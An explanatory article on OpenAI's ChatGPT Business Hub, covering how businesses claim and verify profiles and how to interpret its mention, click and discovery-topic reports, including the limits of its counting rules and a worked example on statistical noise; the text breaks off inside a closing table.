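# ChatGPT's Business Hub: visibility and click data for publishers and search marketers

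## What Business Hub is and why site owners wanted it

Business Hub is a free web portal that OpenAI opened in public beta on 10 November 2026. It lets businesses manage their ChatGPT profiles and see how they appear in ChatGPT. Users must first claim a business by proving to OpenAI that they own it or may act for it. They can then see how often ChatGPT mentions the business, how many clicks ChatGPT sends to its website, and the themes of conversations that cite the website. The portal doesn't show the prompts people gave ChatGPT or comparable figures for rivals.

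This data is basic compared with what site owners have long had for web search. It drew attention because people now find shops, products and articles through ChatGPT, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI could count how often that happened.

### How a business turns up in an answer

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for waterproof walking boots under $150. The reply might recommend a bootmaker by name, show a product card (a small panel with a photo and a price) for a pair that an online shop has in stock, and link to a magazine's review as the source for a remark about how well the soles wear. The bootmaker, shop and magazine could each say that they "appeared in ChatGPT", but they appeared in different ways, any of which can happen without the others. ChatGPT may have recommended the bootmaker without drawing on its website, and the user may not notice the magazine's name even if it supplied most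 of the answer.

The link to the review is a citation, a link to a web page that an AI answer gives as a source. Rijo (2026) points out in *ChatGPT builds mention and click charts for verified businesses* that an answer can name a retailer without drawing on any of the retailer's pages, and can cite a publisher's article while discussing somebody else's product. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software, also separates citations from brand mentions because it thinks they call for different work. It recommends more coverage on other people's sites, such as industry roundups and product comparisons, for a brand that answers don't mention, and pages that are current, clear and easy for software to read for a site that answers don't cite. Whether or not those remedies work, a business that confuses the two problems will probably spend its money on the wrong one.

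"Mention" has a narrower meaning in Business Hub than in ordinary speech. According to Semrush's *ChatGPT Business Hub now shows mentions and clicks*, a brand name alone does not count as a mention. So the bootmaker in the example, which the answer recommended by name, might not see that recommendation in its report.

The other basic counts come from web search and advertising. An impression is counted when a link, a page or a business is shown to a user, though each platform has its own rule for when to add one. In Business Hub, a click is a press on a link from ChatGPT to the business's website, whether or not the page then loads. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. The website's own analytics software can record a referral visit only after the click. A referral visit is one that the software attributes to a link on another site or app. Someone who reads the boot recommendation,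 closes ChatGPT and walks to the shop doesn't appear in the website's records.

### What site owners could see before

Google Search Console is a free service that shows verified site owners their site's impressions and clicks in Google's results, along with the queries people typed. The queries make it especially useful. An owner who sees thousands of impressions for "resole walking boots" but almost no clicks knows what those people wanted and which page they didn't click. Microsoft offers a similar service for Bing, called Webmaster Tools. Both provide first-party data, meaning figures from the platform's own records rather than an outsider's estimates.

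ChatGPT had no counterpart. Rijo mentions confidential reports that OpenAI gave a small group of publishers, but ordinary businesses got no data on its unpaid answers. Meanwhile, people had begun paying for generative engine optimization (GEO), which is work meant to make a business or page appear more often, or more favorably, in AI-generated answers. (Some marketers use AEO, for answer engine optimization, to mean much the same thing.) They wanted to know whether the work had any effect, so they turned to prompt trackers.

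A prompt tracker is a third-party tool that sends a fixed set of prompts to ChatGPT and other AI systems, saves the answers and records who appears in them. The main score is usually a proportion. KLA Group describes the tracker from HubSpot, a marketing software firm, as scoring a brand's visibility by the percentage of tracked prompts for which the brand appears in ChatGPT's response. The tool also saves the full text of each answer and notes which competitors appear when the brand does not. OpenAI was aware of the demand, as its own plugin directory lists a Conductor product that reviews mentions, citations and competitive share.

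The tracker's owner picks the prompts, so the score may not reflect how often users see a brand. Suppose a tracker runs two prompts, and a brand appears in every answer to the first and in no answer to the second. Its score is 50%. If users ask the first question 1,000 times a month and the second 100,000 times, the brand appears in about 1% of the answers they read. If the volumes are swapped, it appears in about 99%. The score is 50% in both cases because the tracker can't account for the volumes, which only OpenAI has. Adding prompts covers more questions but doesn't supply the missing volumes. ChatGPT can also word the same answer differently from one run to the next, which adds noise.

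Some vendors try to estimate the missing volumes from other data. Ahrefs weights the mentions it finds by search demand, so a mention in answer to a popular question counts for more. This is sensible, but it assumes that people ask ChatGPT roughly what they search for. Many ChatGPT questions are a paragraph long and include personal details, such as shoe size, budget and knee problems, that people rarely type together into a search box.

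Site owners could already count the visits they received from ChatGPT. Links from its search answers carry a tag that names ChatGPT as the source, according to Dageno AI's *How to Monitor Brand Mentions in ChatGPT*, which cites OpenAI's guidance for publishers. Ordinary analytics software can read this tag. But a count of visits is hard to interpret without a count of how often the site appeared in ChatGPT's answers. On 7 May 2026, for example, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT handles links. Referrals to websites rose 157% overnight and stayed at the new level, according to Pachal (2026), in *Brands are the biggest winners of ChatGPT's traffic surge*. Many of the extra clicks went to brands' homepages. A marketing manager looking at the site's own records that week would have seen a large rise in visits from ChatGPT and might have credited the latest GEO project. The manager could not have told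 from those records whether ChatGPT was recommending the brand more often or just linking more freely.

Publishers had the opposite worry, that they could do as well as ever on Google while vanishing from ChatGPT. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reports that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by as much as 90% while their Google rankings held steady. (Core updates are Google's periodic broad changes to its ranking systems, which it announces.) Even a much smaller fall would matter, since it would not show up in Search Console. By September, Guaglione (2026), in *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT*, was describing AI citations as an emerging key measure of visibility for publishers and brands. The same article reported that ChatGPT was losing ground to Gemini and Claude, so even perfect figures from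 OpenAI would cover only part of what these companies wanted to know.

### From the first signs to the launch

News of the tool came from outside OpenAI. On Friday 6 November 2026, Juozas Kaziukėnas, founder of the e-commerce research firm Marketplace Pulse, posted on LinkedIn about a banner that invited companies to claim their business in ChatGPT. He recalled seeing the feature's first steps "as early as August" and took the banner as a sign that a launch was close. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Creating ChatGPT Tools For Business For Analytics & Citations*, reported the post the same day and compared the tool to Search Console. The search consultant Glenn Gabe had already called for an "AI Search Console" in 2025.

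Kaziukėnas described a chart showing how many times a business appeared in ChatGPT's responses each day and how many clicks its website links received. Only businesses that had verified their ownership would see it. The tool showed no prompts, no data about users and no ranking against competitors, so Kaziukėnas thought it would not help anyone understand why the counts rose or fell. But Kaziukėnas expected that, together with prompt trackers, it would give accurate first-party data on whether GEO was working. That seems a little generous, because the May change in links moved everybody's clicks at once, and an accurate count would have shown the jump without the reason for it.

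At that point the whole story depended on one person's view of an unreleased interface, as Rijo cautioned, and OpenAI had said nothing in public. Four days later, on Tuesday 10 November, OpenAI published *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT*, which presented the program as a new way for businesses to reach the 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week. That figure is OpenAI's own, and at the end of July the company had put its active users at more than 1 billion, as reported in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The 1.2 billion figure counts everyone who opens ChatGPT in a week, including those who want help with homework or code, so it doesn't show how many people see an answer in which a business appears.

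The launch confirmed the main points of Kaziukėnas's account, including the absence of prompts, and added a report on discovery topics, which that account had not included. OpenAI defines these as "common themes across conversations where their website is cited" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Businesses in ChatGPT Now Live*). They are the closest thing in Business Hub to Search Console's list of queries, but much vaguer, because each theme is OpenAI's summary of many conversations rather than something a user wrote. Since they cover only conversations that cite the business's website, a business that ChatGPT often recommends but whose website it seldom cites may learn little from them.

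### The parts of the product and a confusing name

OpenAI's name for the whole program is Businesses in ChatGPT, and Business Hub is the portal to it. It has four main parts:

- **The profile** holds the business's details and, after verification, carries a blue check.
- **The product feed** is a file in which a retailer lists its goods with prices and availability. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT*, the sign-up page, promises only that ChatGPT "may use" this information in its answers.
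- **The reports** contain the mentions, clicks and discovery topics.
- **Business Agents** are chat assistants that answer customers' questions from a company's own product and policy information.

The reports are the subject from here on, and the other parts matter only where they affect the numbers.

Business Agents do come close to doing so. *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* (Constantin, 2026) explains that when a business shows up in an answer, a user can open its profile and talk to its agent in a chat that ChatGPT labels and keeps separate from its own answers. A company can also pay for an ad that leads to its agent. Rijo (2026), in *Businesses gain ChatGPT click and mention counts in OpenAI's Business Hub*, sees this as a direct tie between the free profile and OpenAI's ad sales. OpenAI says that paying does not change how often ChatGPT recommends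 a business, according to Constantin, who cites the trade publication Digiday. For now, the agents are open only to eligible online shops and online service businesses in the United States, while the portal is available wherever OpenAI supports ChatGPT. The agents and the portal were both free at launch, according to *OpenAI Launches Businesses In ChatGPT* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Business Hub concerns what ChatGPT shows the public, and is separate from ChatGPT Business, a subscription that companies buy so their staff can use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT Business was called ChatGPT Team until 29 August 2025. Companies pay for each user, and a standard seat cost $25 a month in August 2026, or $20 a month on an annual plan (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI launches Premium seats for ChatGPT Business*).

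*OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Business* (2026), from the Indian news site Ummid, confuses Business Hub with the ChatGPT Business subscription. It uses the subscription's name for the November launch and dates the launch to Wednesday the 11th. The date is understandable, since it was already past midnight in India when the first American reports appeared. The name is more likely to mislead readers. ChatGPT Business has its own usage analytics, which cover activity inside a company's workspace, and a site owner who searches for "ChatGPT Business analytics" may well end up reading about those.

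## Claiming a business and opening the reports

A business's reports are available only after two checks. Someone must claim the business by showing that they control its phone number, email, website or Shopify store, then prove their identity, usually with a government ID. OpenAI approves the claim and the identity separately, according to Makhana Mornings' *Claiming a business in ChatGPT is not buying visibility* (2026), so an owner whose claim has been approved may still be unable to open the reports.

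Heather Mansfield, whose website advises charities on digital marketing, estimates in *How to Claim Your Nonprofit's Business Profile on ChatGPT* (Nonprofit Tech for Good, 2026) that the two checks take about 20 to 30 minutes. Her estimate probably excludes any wait while OpenAI reviews the claim, so it makes sense to start some days before anyone needs the figures.

### Who is eligible

The portal is available wherever ChatGPT is, but not to every business. Rijo reports that, according to the sign-up page, eligibility depends on the applicant's authority to act for the business, the industry, the location and OpenAI's "verification and integrity checks". These terms are vague, so many owners will have to apply to find out whether they qualify.

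OpenAI doesn't offer verification in every country where it offers ChatGPT. According to Nonprofit Tech for Good, verification is available in the United States, Canada, many countries in Europe and Asia, and a few in the Middle East and Africa. Owners elsewhere can claim a profile, but for now they can't update it or open the reports, because both require verification.

Local shops and restaurants face tighter limits than online businesses. On 20 November 2026 OpenAI's help page still had this rule: "Local stores and restaurants can currently claim only an existing U.S. listing." A café in Leeds could not claim its profile, though an online shop in the same city probably could. RecoRadar's *Should we claim ChatGPT Business Hub for our local clients* (2026) quotes wording that suggests OpenAI had relaxed the rule by 1 December. RecoRadar audits how often AI systems name local businesses,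 and sells to marketing agencies. Businesses could now claim some listings outside the United States through their phone number or website domain, but adding a new local listing was still "generally unavailable". The café may therefore find a listing it can claim if it searches again, but if ChatGPT has no listing for it, there may be nothing to claim.

### Finding or adding the listing

The applicant first signs in to ChatGPT, and the claim stays with the account they use. Stone (2026), in *How Crypto Companies Can Claim a ChatGPT Business Profile*, recommends a company-controlled work account rather than an employee's personal one. With a personal account, the company could lose access to the profile when the employee leaves.

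The applicant then searches for the business by name in Business Hub. A profile may already exist even if the business has never dealt with OpenAI, which compiles profiles from Google, Bing, Yelp and public business websites, according to Nonprofit Tech for Good. If the profile is there, the applicant selects it and chooses to claim it.

If there is no profile, an online business may see an option to add one. Mansfield used it to create a profile for Nonprofit Tech for Good, choosing the category "Nonprofit Organization" and entering a website, postal address, phone number and legal status. Business Hub saved the profile as a draft and prompted her to complete an identity check. Stone warns that the option for a physical location may lead only to a waitlist, so a company that operates mainly online is better off picking the website option at this stage.

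OpenAI asks for the legal name on the business's official registration documents, with any trading name in a separate field. The address and tax number should match those documents too. According to the help-page passages that RecoRadar quotes, if an applicant creates a new profile through the identity check, OpenAI publishes it automatically on approval, and only unpublished drafts can be deleted. A draft with errors could therefore become a public profile that its owner can correct but can't delete.

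### Verifying the claim

OpenAI's help page describes four ways to verify a claim, and Business Hub shows only the ones available for that business. Advertisers can instead ask their OpenAI representative for help, as can customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's plan for large organizations.

| Route | What the applicant does | Whom it suits | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business phone | Enters a code from a text or automated call | A small business whose owner answers the listed number | The listed number is old, or it leads to a switchboard |
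| Business email | Enters a code from an email | A business with a working address in its public listing | The address is old, or nobody reads its inbox |
| DNS record | Adds a line of text to the domain's settings | An online business or publisher with access to those settings | The record is in the wrong place or has the wrong name |
| Shopify | Connects the store | A merchant already on Shopify | The identity check may still follow |
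| OpenAI representative | Contacts the representative | A large advertiser or Enterprise customer | Other businesses can't use this route |

According to Stone, phone and email verification are quickest when the details already match the public listing. They suit a plumber or a small shop well. At a large company, the main number often goes to a call center, where an automated call with a code is unlikely to reach the person making the claim.

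The DNS route uses the Domain Name System, which tells computers where to find a domain's website and email. The owner of a domain can also store short pieces of text there, called TXT records. ChatGPT gives the applicant a specific text to add, and OpenAI then checks for it. Only someone with access to the domain's settings could have added it, so its presence shows that the applicant controls the domain or can get help from someone who does.

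The usual mistake is entering the record's full address when the DNS provider adds the domain name automatically, as many do. If the required record is at "check.bootmaker.com", typing that full address creates a record at "check.bootmaker.com.bootmaker.com", and the check fails because OpenAI finds nothing at the correct address. Typing only "check" in the host name field fixes this. A correct record can also fail at first because DNS changes take time to spread, and Stone advises trying again later instead of adding a second record. The applicant may also have edited the settings at the wrong company, such as the one that sold the domain when the web host manages the DNS.

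Shopify merchants can start from Business Hub or from Shopify's admin pages. OpenAI says connecting a store will "streamline verification", Rijo reports, and the store's product details, prices and stock then come in through Shopify's catalog. This is the easiest option for merchants who already have a Shopify store, but a business can be claimed without one.

After the applicant completes one of the four self-service routes, Business Hub shows the message "Claim received, review in progress", and OpenAI sends an email when it finishes the review. The business has no blue check at this point.

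### The identity check

Applicants may have more to do after OpenAI approves their claim. Greg Sterling (2026), in *ChatGBP, AI Sidebar, Google Says 99% Use It, Yahoo AI, the Broligarchs* for the local-search publication Near Media, describes using the DNS route and then facing a second identity check. Sterling calls the process "fairly simple but not friction-free".

Persona, an identity-verification company, runs this check for OpenAI. It may ask for a government ID, business registration details or proof that the applicant can act for the business. The requirements seem to vary. Mansfield mentions an ID and a photo, while Elizabeth Rule, of the local-search agency Sterling Sky, lists a video of the applicant's face, a passport or similar ID, and the business's tax or government number. It is safest to have all of these ready.

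Persona provides a QR code or a secure link, and the applicant doesn't have to install an app. Stone suggests opening the link on a computer with a webcam if the check freezes on a phone. Stone also expects scammers to send fake "re-verify your listing" emails, since a system that collects passport photos is an attractive target for impersonation. Typing ChatGPT's address into the browser is safer than following a link in a message.

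According to Makhana Mornings, the owner needs approval from Persona to publish changes, connect a product feed and view the reports. OpenAI's help page says only that a feature "may still ask" for Persona after an applicant has verified a website or connected Shopify. Anyone who wants the reports should expect to need Persona's approval.

### Editing the profile and opening the reports

The owner can now edit the profile, though perhaps only a small part of it. Mansfield could change only the profile picture, the cover image and the "About" text. Stone tells owners to check the name, category, services, area, website and phone number as well. Mansfield and Stone may be describing different kinds of business, or Business Hub may accept some details only during setup. It is better to get these details right in the draft, since they may not be editable later.

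The reports open in the same portal and cover the past 7 or 28 days. Nonprofit Tech for Good got access to the previous 28 days as soon as it passed verification. But OpenAI shows figures only when there is enough activity to protect users' privacy, as Kanchwala notes, and Stone warns that a new profile may show nothing for a while. An empty report doesn't necessarily mean that a small business's claim has failed or that ChatGPT never mentions it.

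### Publishers, agencies and companies with several brands

It is uncertain whether every news publisher can claim its business. OpenAI's general eligibility statement neither includes nor excludes news publishers, but it makes industry one of the criteria. A publisher should also read OpenAI's separate policy for Businesses in ChatGPT before submitting anyone's passport. Nonprofit Tech for Good, which publishes articles and runs courses, claimed successfully. Its success is mildly encouraging, but it claimed as a nonprofit and isn't a news organization, so it doesn't show that a newspaper can do the same.

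The identity check makes it hard for an agency to claim a client's profile, even though OpenAI accepts people with authority to represent a business. Rule says that Sterling Sky helps its clients set up their profiles but "can't do it directly for them", because of the face video and the documents. The client should make the claim and then add the agency under "Admins" in Business Hub, using the email address of the agency worker's own ChatGPT account. The agency can help beforehand, for example by adding the DNS record if it manages the client's domain.

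A company with several brands or branches will probably need to make several claims. Claiming the main brand does not cover its other locations, according to Stone, and each set of reports covers one business, according to RecoRadar. OpenAI plans tools for organizations with more complex needs but has given no date.

It is unclear whether one profile can cover a brand that runs on several domains, such as a .com for Americans and a .co.uk for Britons. The DNS route only proves control of a particular domain. Companies that advertise with OpenAI or have an Enterprise plan can ask their representative. Others should check which domain their profile covers before treating its clicks as the brand's total.

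### What the profile and product feed change

A business that passes both checks gets a blue check mark and some influence over what ChatGPT shows about it. Under its terms, OpenAI can still use other sources, and, as Makhana Mornings points out, claiming a listing does not give the business exclusive control of it. If an old Yelp page has the wrong opening hours, the owner should correct them there too, because ChatGPT might still use them.

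The product feed is probably the most useful part for retailers. It supplies prices and stock levels that ChatGPT might otherwise have to find on web pages, which may be out of date. OpenAI said in its launch announcement that feeds would help people explore products with "the most accurate and up-to-date details". Rijo noticed that this is a stronger commitment than the "may use" on the sign-up page, and the weaker wording is the safer basis for planning. Even a perfect feed doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will recommend a retailer's products.

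Shopify merchants may gain less from the product side of claiming a business, because OpenAI already brings their eligible products into ChatGPT through Shopify's catalog. Their main reasons to claim are the reports, the blue check and the chance to create a Business Agent.

Business Agents are limited to eligible US online shops and online service businesses, so most local trades will see a message that the "agent builder isn't available yet". An eligible owner builds and tests the agent, then decides separately whether to publish it. Sterling explains that the agent answers from the profile, the company's website and any product data. It also follows guidelines that the owner sets. It can describe a pair of boots and link to the shop, but it can't sell them, book a fitting or check an order. If the owner pays for an ad that leads to the agent, OpenAI labels the ad and keeps it separate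 from ChatGPT's answers. Publishing an agent doesn't commit the owner to advertising, and neither does the offer of a $500 ad credit that many owners see after claiming a business. The credit is for new advertisers who first spend $500 of their own, and the offer ends on 31 December 2026.

### Whether claiming makes a business more visible

OpenAI says on its help page, as quoted by RecoRadar, "Claiming a profile or disputing ownership doesn't change its visibility in ChatGPT." OpenAI has also said, more cautiously, that claiming doesn't guarantee higher placement or sales. That statement alone would leave room for a small advantage, but the one on the help page rules it out.

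Sterling notes that OpenAI guarantees neither ranking nor appearance, but writes, "I suspect there will be some improved visibility." Mansfield also thinks verified nonprofits will probably get more mentions. Neither offers any data, and both wrote within about two weeks of the launch, when hardly anyone could have had enough evidence to judge. OpenAI knows its own system, so its statement should carry more weight than their guesses, although it has an obvious interest in assuring users that businesses can't sign up for better treatment.

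Sterling and OpenAI could both be right. Suppose the bootmaker claims its profile and uploads a feed that lists waterproof boots at $140, in stock. Someone then asks for waterproof boots under $150. If ChatGPT previously had no current price for that pair, it may now include them because the feed shows they fit the budget. The bootmaker would appear more often after claiming its profile, but because of the product data rather than the claim. An accountant who claims a profile and adds a cover photo hasn't supplied any such data.

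A retailer who wants to know which explanation fits should save the first report, because most of its 28 days will fall before the claim if Business Hub fills in the earlier figures. It would also help to wait a few weeks after the claim before uploading the feed, because if the retailer does both on the same day, the reports won't show which one caused a change.

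## What the reports count and what they leave out

Business Hub shows a verified business three counts (mentions, profile views and website clicks) and a short list of discovery topics. In the passage of its launch announcement that Schwartz quotes, OpenAI promises only the "number of mentions and website clicks a business receives". It doesn't specify there whether a recommendation without a link is a mention, or whether three appearances in one conversation count once or three times. The same month of activity could produce very different totals depending on the rule.

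### The layout and the time periods

According to Everything-PR's *ChatGPT Business Hub* (2026), which relies largely on Rijo's reporting, the reports have two tabs. The Brand insights tab has a tile for each count, a chart of mentions over time and a panel with the top five discovery topics. The Agent insights tab is for Business Agents.

The 7-day and 28-day views both cover whole weeks, so a shop that is busiest on Saturdays always has one Saturday in its 7-day total and four in its 28-day total. But the periods move forward each day, so small changes are easy to misread. If the 28-day click total is 84 on Monday and 87 on Tuesday, the newest day had three more clicks than the day that dropped out, and the shop didn't necessarily get three clicks in between. One very busy day will raise the 28-day total for four weeks. The total will then fall when that day drops out, even if recent clicks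 are steady.

An owner can avoid this by writing down the 7-day figures on the same weekday every week, since those periods don't overlap and can be added up or compared. It is unclear whether Business Hub can export its figures or send them to other software through an API, so the safe option for now is to enter them in a spreadsheet by hand. It is also unclear how long OpenAI takes to process a day's activity. If the latest day were missing entirely, a 7-day total would be about 14% too low and a 28-day total less than 4% too low.

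Before the tool launched, Kaziukėnas mentioned daily figures for both appearances and clicks. Everything-PR lists a chart only for mentions, so owners may get only totals for clicks.

Some figures may not appear because activity is below a threshold, and Everything-PR notes that OpenAI hasn't said what its thresholds are. If the threshold were 50 mentions in the chosen period, a business with 80 mentions spread evenly over 28 days would see a figure in the 28-day view but not in the 7-day view, where it would have only 20. A small business may therefore find data in the longer view when the shorter one shows none. Recording a missing figure as zero would be misleading, because a rise from 45 mentions to 55 would look like a rise from 0 to 55.

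### What counts as a mention

Published sources disagree on what counts as a mention. Rijo reports that Kaziukėnas described the count as the number of times a business appeared in ChatGPT's responses, and Everything-PR describes it as how often ChatGPT "named the business". But Semrush says a brand name alone doesn't count.

The sentence in OpenAI's announcement neither supports Semrush's claim nor rules it out. Semrush may have relied on a help page or a note in the portal. Its version still seems more believable, because few people would guess, without seeing a definition, that naming a business doesn't count as a mention. However, Semrush sells its own AI visibility tools, so it benefits when readers notice the limits of a free one.

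Such a rule would also make it easier for OpenAI to credit the right business. If the bootmaker were called Summit, a search of ChatGPT's answers for that word would also return references to mountain tops and meetings of heads of government. A product card or link points to one particular business, so counting those could lead to far fewer mistakes.

It is less clear what has to accompany the name. It might be a link to the business's website, a product card or a link to its ChatGPT profile. The table shows how four answers would count for Summit under a loose rule and a strict rule. It assumes that nothing else in the conversation links to Summit's website.

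| What the answer contains | A mention if any appearance counts? | A mention if a bare name doesn't count? | Can it lead to a website click? | Can it affect discovery topics? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summit's name, with no link | Yes | No | No | No |
| A product card for Summit's boots | Yes | Probably | Only if the card links to Summit's site | Unclear |
| A link to Summit's leather-care guide, in an answer about a rival's boots | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
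| Summit's name and a link to a shop that sells its boots | Yes | Unclear | No | No |

The strict rule would affect well-known brands most. ChatGPT could name Summit first in every list of walking boots while Summit's mention count barely rose. A prompt tracker that looks for names would give Summit a near-perfect score over the same period, and both figures could be correct.

When ChatGPT shows a product card, it is unclear which business gets the mention. A shop may be selling Summit's boots, and OpenAI could credit either business or both. If the answer links to the shop, a user who follows the link and buys the boots gives Summit a sale, but the shop gets the click. A brand that sells only through other companies' shops could therefore make many sales through ChatGPT and have almost no clicks in its report.

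ChatGPT cites many news and magazine articles, like Summit's leather-care guide, in answers about something else. Gabe's 2025 proposal for an AI Search Console would have included these citations, since he wanted to count answers that reference or quote a site's content. Business Hub may not count them as mentions. If it doesn't, a magazine could get 300 clicks and only 100 mentions in a month, a click-through rate of 300%. A publisher whose report shows many more clicks than mentions would have fairly good evidence that OpenAI leaves citations out of the mention count.

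### Website clicks and profile views

A click isn't a confirmed visit, as Rijo points out, and the reports don't show whether the person who clicked bought anything.

If one person presses the same link twice, it is unclear whether OpenAI counts one click or two. It is also unclear whether the total includes clicks on ads. Before the launch, Schwartz understood the tool to cover unpaid answers and to be separate from ChatGPT's advertising. A business that starts an ad campaign can check this roughly. If its click total in Business Hub rises by about the number of clicks in its ad report, the total probably includes ad clicks.

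A profile view presumably means someone opened the business's ChatGPT profile. A user may reach the website through a link in the answer without opening the profile, or may find a phone number in the profile and never visit the site. If each person views the profile at most once and clicks at most once, 40 profile views and 30 clicks could come from between 40 and 70 people. For a dentist or a plumber, profile views may be the more useful count, because a customer who has the phone number may not need the website.

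### Discovery topics

OpenAI defines discovery topics as common themes in conversations that cite the business's website. This definition is clearer than its description of the counts. OpenAI also says the insights can help businesses "understand how they're represented", but a list of themes is not enough to show that. If "boot durability" is one of Summit's topics, ChatGPT may have described the boots as durable or as likely to fall apart.

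The topics may also cover only a small, unrepresentative share of the conversations in which a business appears. Suppose ChatGPT recommends Summit's boots in 900 conversations without citing its website, and cites the leather-care guide in another 100. Summit's top topic might then be "cleaning leather", although nine in ten of the conversations were about choosing boots.

The panel shows only five topics, so a topic can disappear from it without becoming less common. For example, "boot care" might cover 60 conversations one month. The next month, OpenAI's system might split the same subject into "waterproofing" and "resoling", with 30 conversations each. If Summit's five largest topics each have at least 35, neither new topic appears, and boot care seems to have vanished. The owner might then stop writing about it even though people ask about it as often as before.

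### How the unit of counting changes the figures

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about boots for a week of walking in Scotland. The first answer recommends a pair from Summit and links to the product page. The user asks about sizes, and ChatGPT links to the product page again and to Summit's size guide. Finally, the user asks how to look after the boots, and ChatGPT links to the product page a third time, along with the leather-care guide and the repair service. The user clicks one link in the whole conversation.

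OpenAI could count this as one conversation, three answers or six links. Most conversations probably lead to no clicks, so the last two columns of the table use a hypothetical 100 conversations like this one, with six clicks in total.

| Unit | Count in one conversation | Click-through rate with one click | Count in 100 conversations | Click-through rate with six clicks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
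| Conversation | 1 | 100% | 100 | 6% |
| Answer | 3 | 33% | 300 | 2% |
| Link | 6 | 17% | 600 | 1% |

The users did exactly the same things in every row, but a manager would probably be pleased with 6% and worried by 1%.

The choice of unit can determine whether a change looks good or bad. Suppose OpenAI doubles the number of links in each answer, and the 100 conversations now bring Summit eight clicks instead of six. The click-through rate per conversation rises from 6% to 8%. The rate per link falls from 1% to about 0.7% because there are now 1,200 links, although Summit gets a third more clicks. Similarly, if people start to ask more follow-up questions, a count of answers will go up even though no more people are asking about boots.

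Kaziukėnas's description refers to appearances in responses, which suggests that Business Hub counts answers. But that description predates the launch, and OpenAI's confidential 2025 report for publishers counted distinct conversations instead, according to an account that Rijo cites. It would therefore be a mistake to compare a rate from that report with, for example, the 24 clicks and 690 mentions in a Business Hub dashboard that Rijo describes. Forrester (2026) argues in *Google, OpenAI, And Microsoft Now Report AI Visibility* that the three companies' figures will never agree because each company counts something different.

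A small business could try to work out the counting rules itself. Suppose Summit usually gets about 10 mentions a day. One day its staff hold 30 conversations in which ChatGPT names Summit without a link or a product card. A week later they hold 30 more, each with three answers that link to Summit's website. They record what every answer contained, because ChatGPT won't always produce the kind of answer the test needs.

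If the count stays near 10 on the day without links and jumps on the day with them, bare names probably don't count. The size of the jump would also help identify the unit. About 30 extra mentions would suggest that OpenAI counts conversations, and about 90 would suggest that it counts answers. A rise well above 90 would suggest that it counts links, if many of the answers contained several. The daily count normally varies by only about three either side of 10, so even a rise of 30 would stand out.

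The linked conversations are essential to the test because, without them, a flat count might just mean that OpenAI filters out repeated conversations from the same accounts. The test would also add false mentions to Summit's 28-day total for several weeks, so the staff should note the dates.

### What OpenAI withholds, and why

The reports don't include prompts, the text of conversations, data about users or figures for competitors. The tiles, chart and topics that Everything-PR describes don't break the totals down by page.

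Marketers complain most about the prompts. As Rijo puts it, a business gets "the score but not the reasons behind it". The score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people ask relevant questions and on how often ChatGPT mentions the business in reply. Suppose Summit's mentions rise from 1,000 to 1,200 in a month. Conversations about walking boots may have risen from 10,000 to 12,000 because winter is coming, with ChatGPT still mentioning Summit in 10% of them. Or there may still be 10,000 conversations, and ChatGPT now mentions Summit in 12% of them. Higher demand would be a reason to order more stock, while a higher share might mean that Summit's new product pages are working. Figures for rivals would help distinguish these explanations, since winter should increase mentions of most bootmakers.

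Figures for each page would be especially useful to publishers. A magazine with 10,000 articles and 500 clicks from ChatGPT can use its own analytics to see where many of those visitors landed. But it can't identify the articles that ChatGPT cited and nobody clicked, which may be most of the articles it cited.

OpenAI says it uses thresholds to protect users' privacy, and that it doesn't share their conversations with businesses. This includes chats with a business's own agent, so a shop can't read what customers ask its agent in ChatGPT, though it can usually read what they ask an ordinary chat tool on its website.

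The privacy argument for withholding prompts is strong. Someone asking for boots to wear after foot surgery might mention the hospital, the date and a small home town, and removing their name would do little to hide who they were. A search engine can publish short queries that many people typed in the same words, but few people write identical prompts, so OpenAI would have very few to publish under the same rule. Grouping conversations into themes is a sensible way around this, and the thresholds help when numbers are small. Without them, a village lawyer who saw "contesting a will" as the theme of a single conversation might well guess who had asked.

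Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding the rest. Nobody could learn anything about a particular user from a rival's monthly total or from the number of conversations behind a popular topic. OpenAI may instead have commercial reasons, since many businesses would object to competitors seeing their figures. But it could address much of the marketers' complaint without showing anyone's words or any rival's totals, for example by listing 50 topics instead of five, with a count beside each.

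Buying ads doesn't give a business access to the prompts. According to a Search Engine Land article on changes to OpenAI's privacy policy, advertisers receive only combined figures such as total views or clicks, not conversations, chat histories, personal details or the memories that ChatGPT keeps about its users. This is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI is keeping prompts out of the free reports to sell them to advertisers. It also makes prompts unlikely to appear in Business Hub soon, because OpenAI would be giving away data it doesn't offer to paying advertisers.

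## Reading a month of numbers and checking them against site records

The caption at the top of Rijo's launch report describes a dashboard with 690 mentions and 24 clicks in 28 days. It names no business, so the figures could be real or illustrative. According to Everything-PR, the first live dashboards, which appeared online on 10 November, had much lower click rates than OpenAI's own example. The caption's figures are small and uneven, which suggests they came from a real company rather than a designer, but that is a guess. They are useful as a worked example but make a poor benchmark, because one unidentified business can't show what is normal.

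### How much of a change could be chance

Suppose the figures belong to Summit, the bootmaker. Its click-through rate is 24 divided by 690, or 3.5%, which is about one click for every 29 mentions.

If the same month happened again, with the same questions and answers, Summit probably wouldn't get exactly 24 clicks, because some people would choose differently. When each mention has a small, independent chance of a click, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (its typical variation) is the square root of the average. The square root of 24 is about 4.9, and 95% of results fall within roughly two standard deviations, so a quick estimate of the range is 14 to 34 clicks. An exact calculation gives about 15 to 36, so Summit's underlying click rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5.2% of mentions.

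A rise from 24 clicks to 37 next month would not be enough to show a real improvement, because both counts vary by chance. A simple test is to divide the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. A result of 2 or more, in either direction, happens by chance only about one time in 20. For a rise from 24 to 40, the difference is 16 and the square root of 64 is 8, so the result is 2. The table applies the same test to other counts.

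| Count this month | A rise stands out at | A fall stands out at | Smallest rise that stands out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 22 | 2 | 120% |
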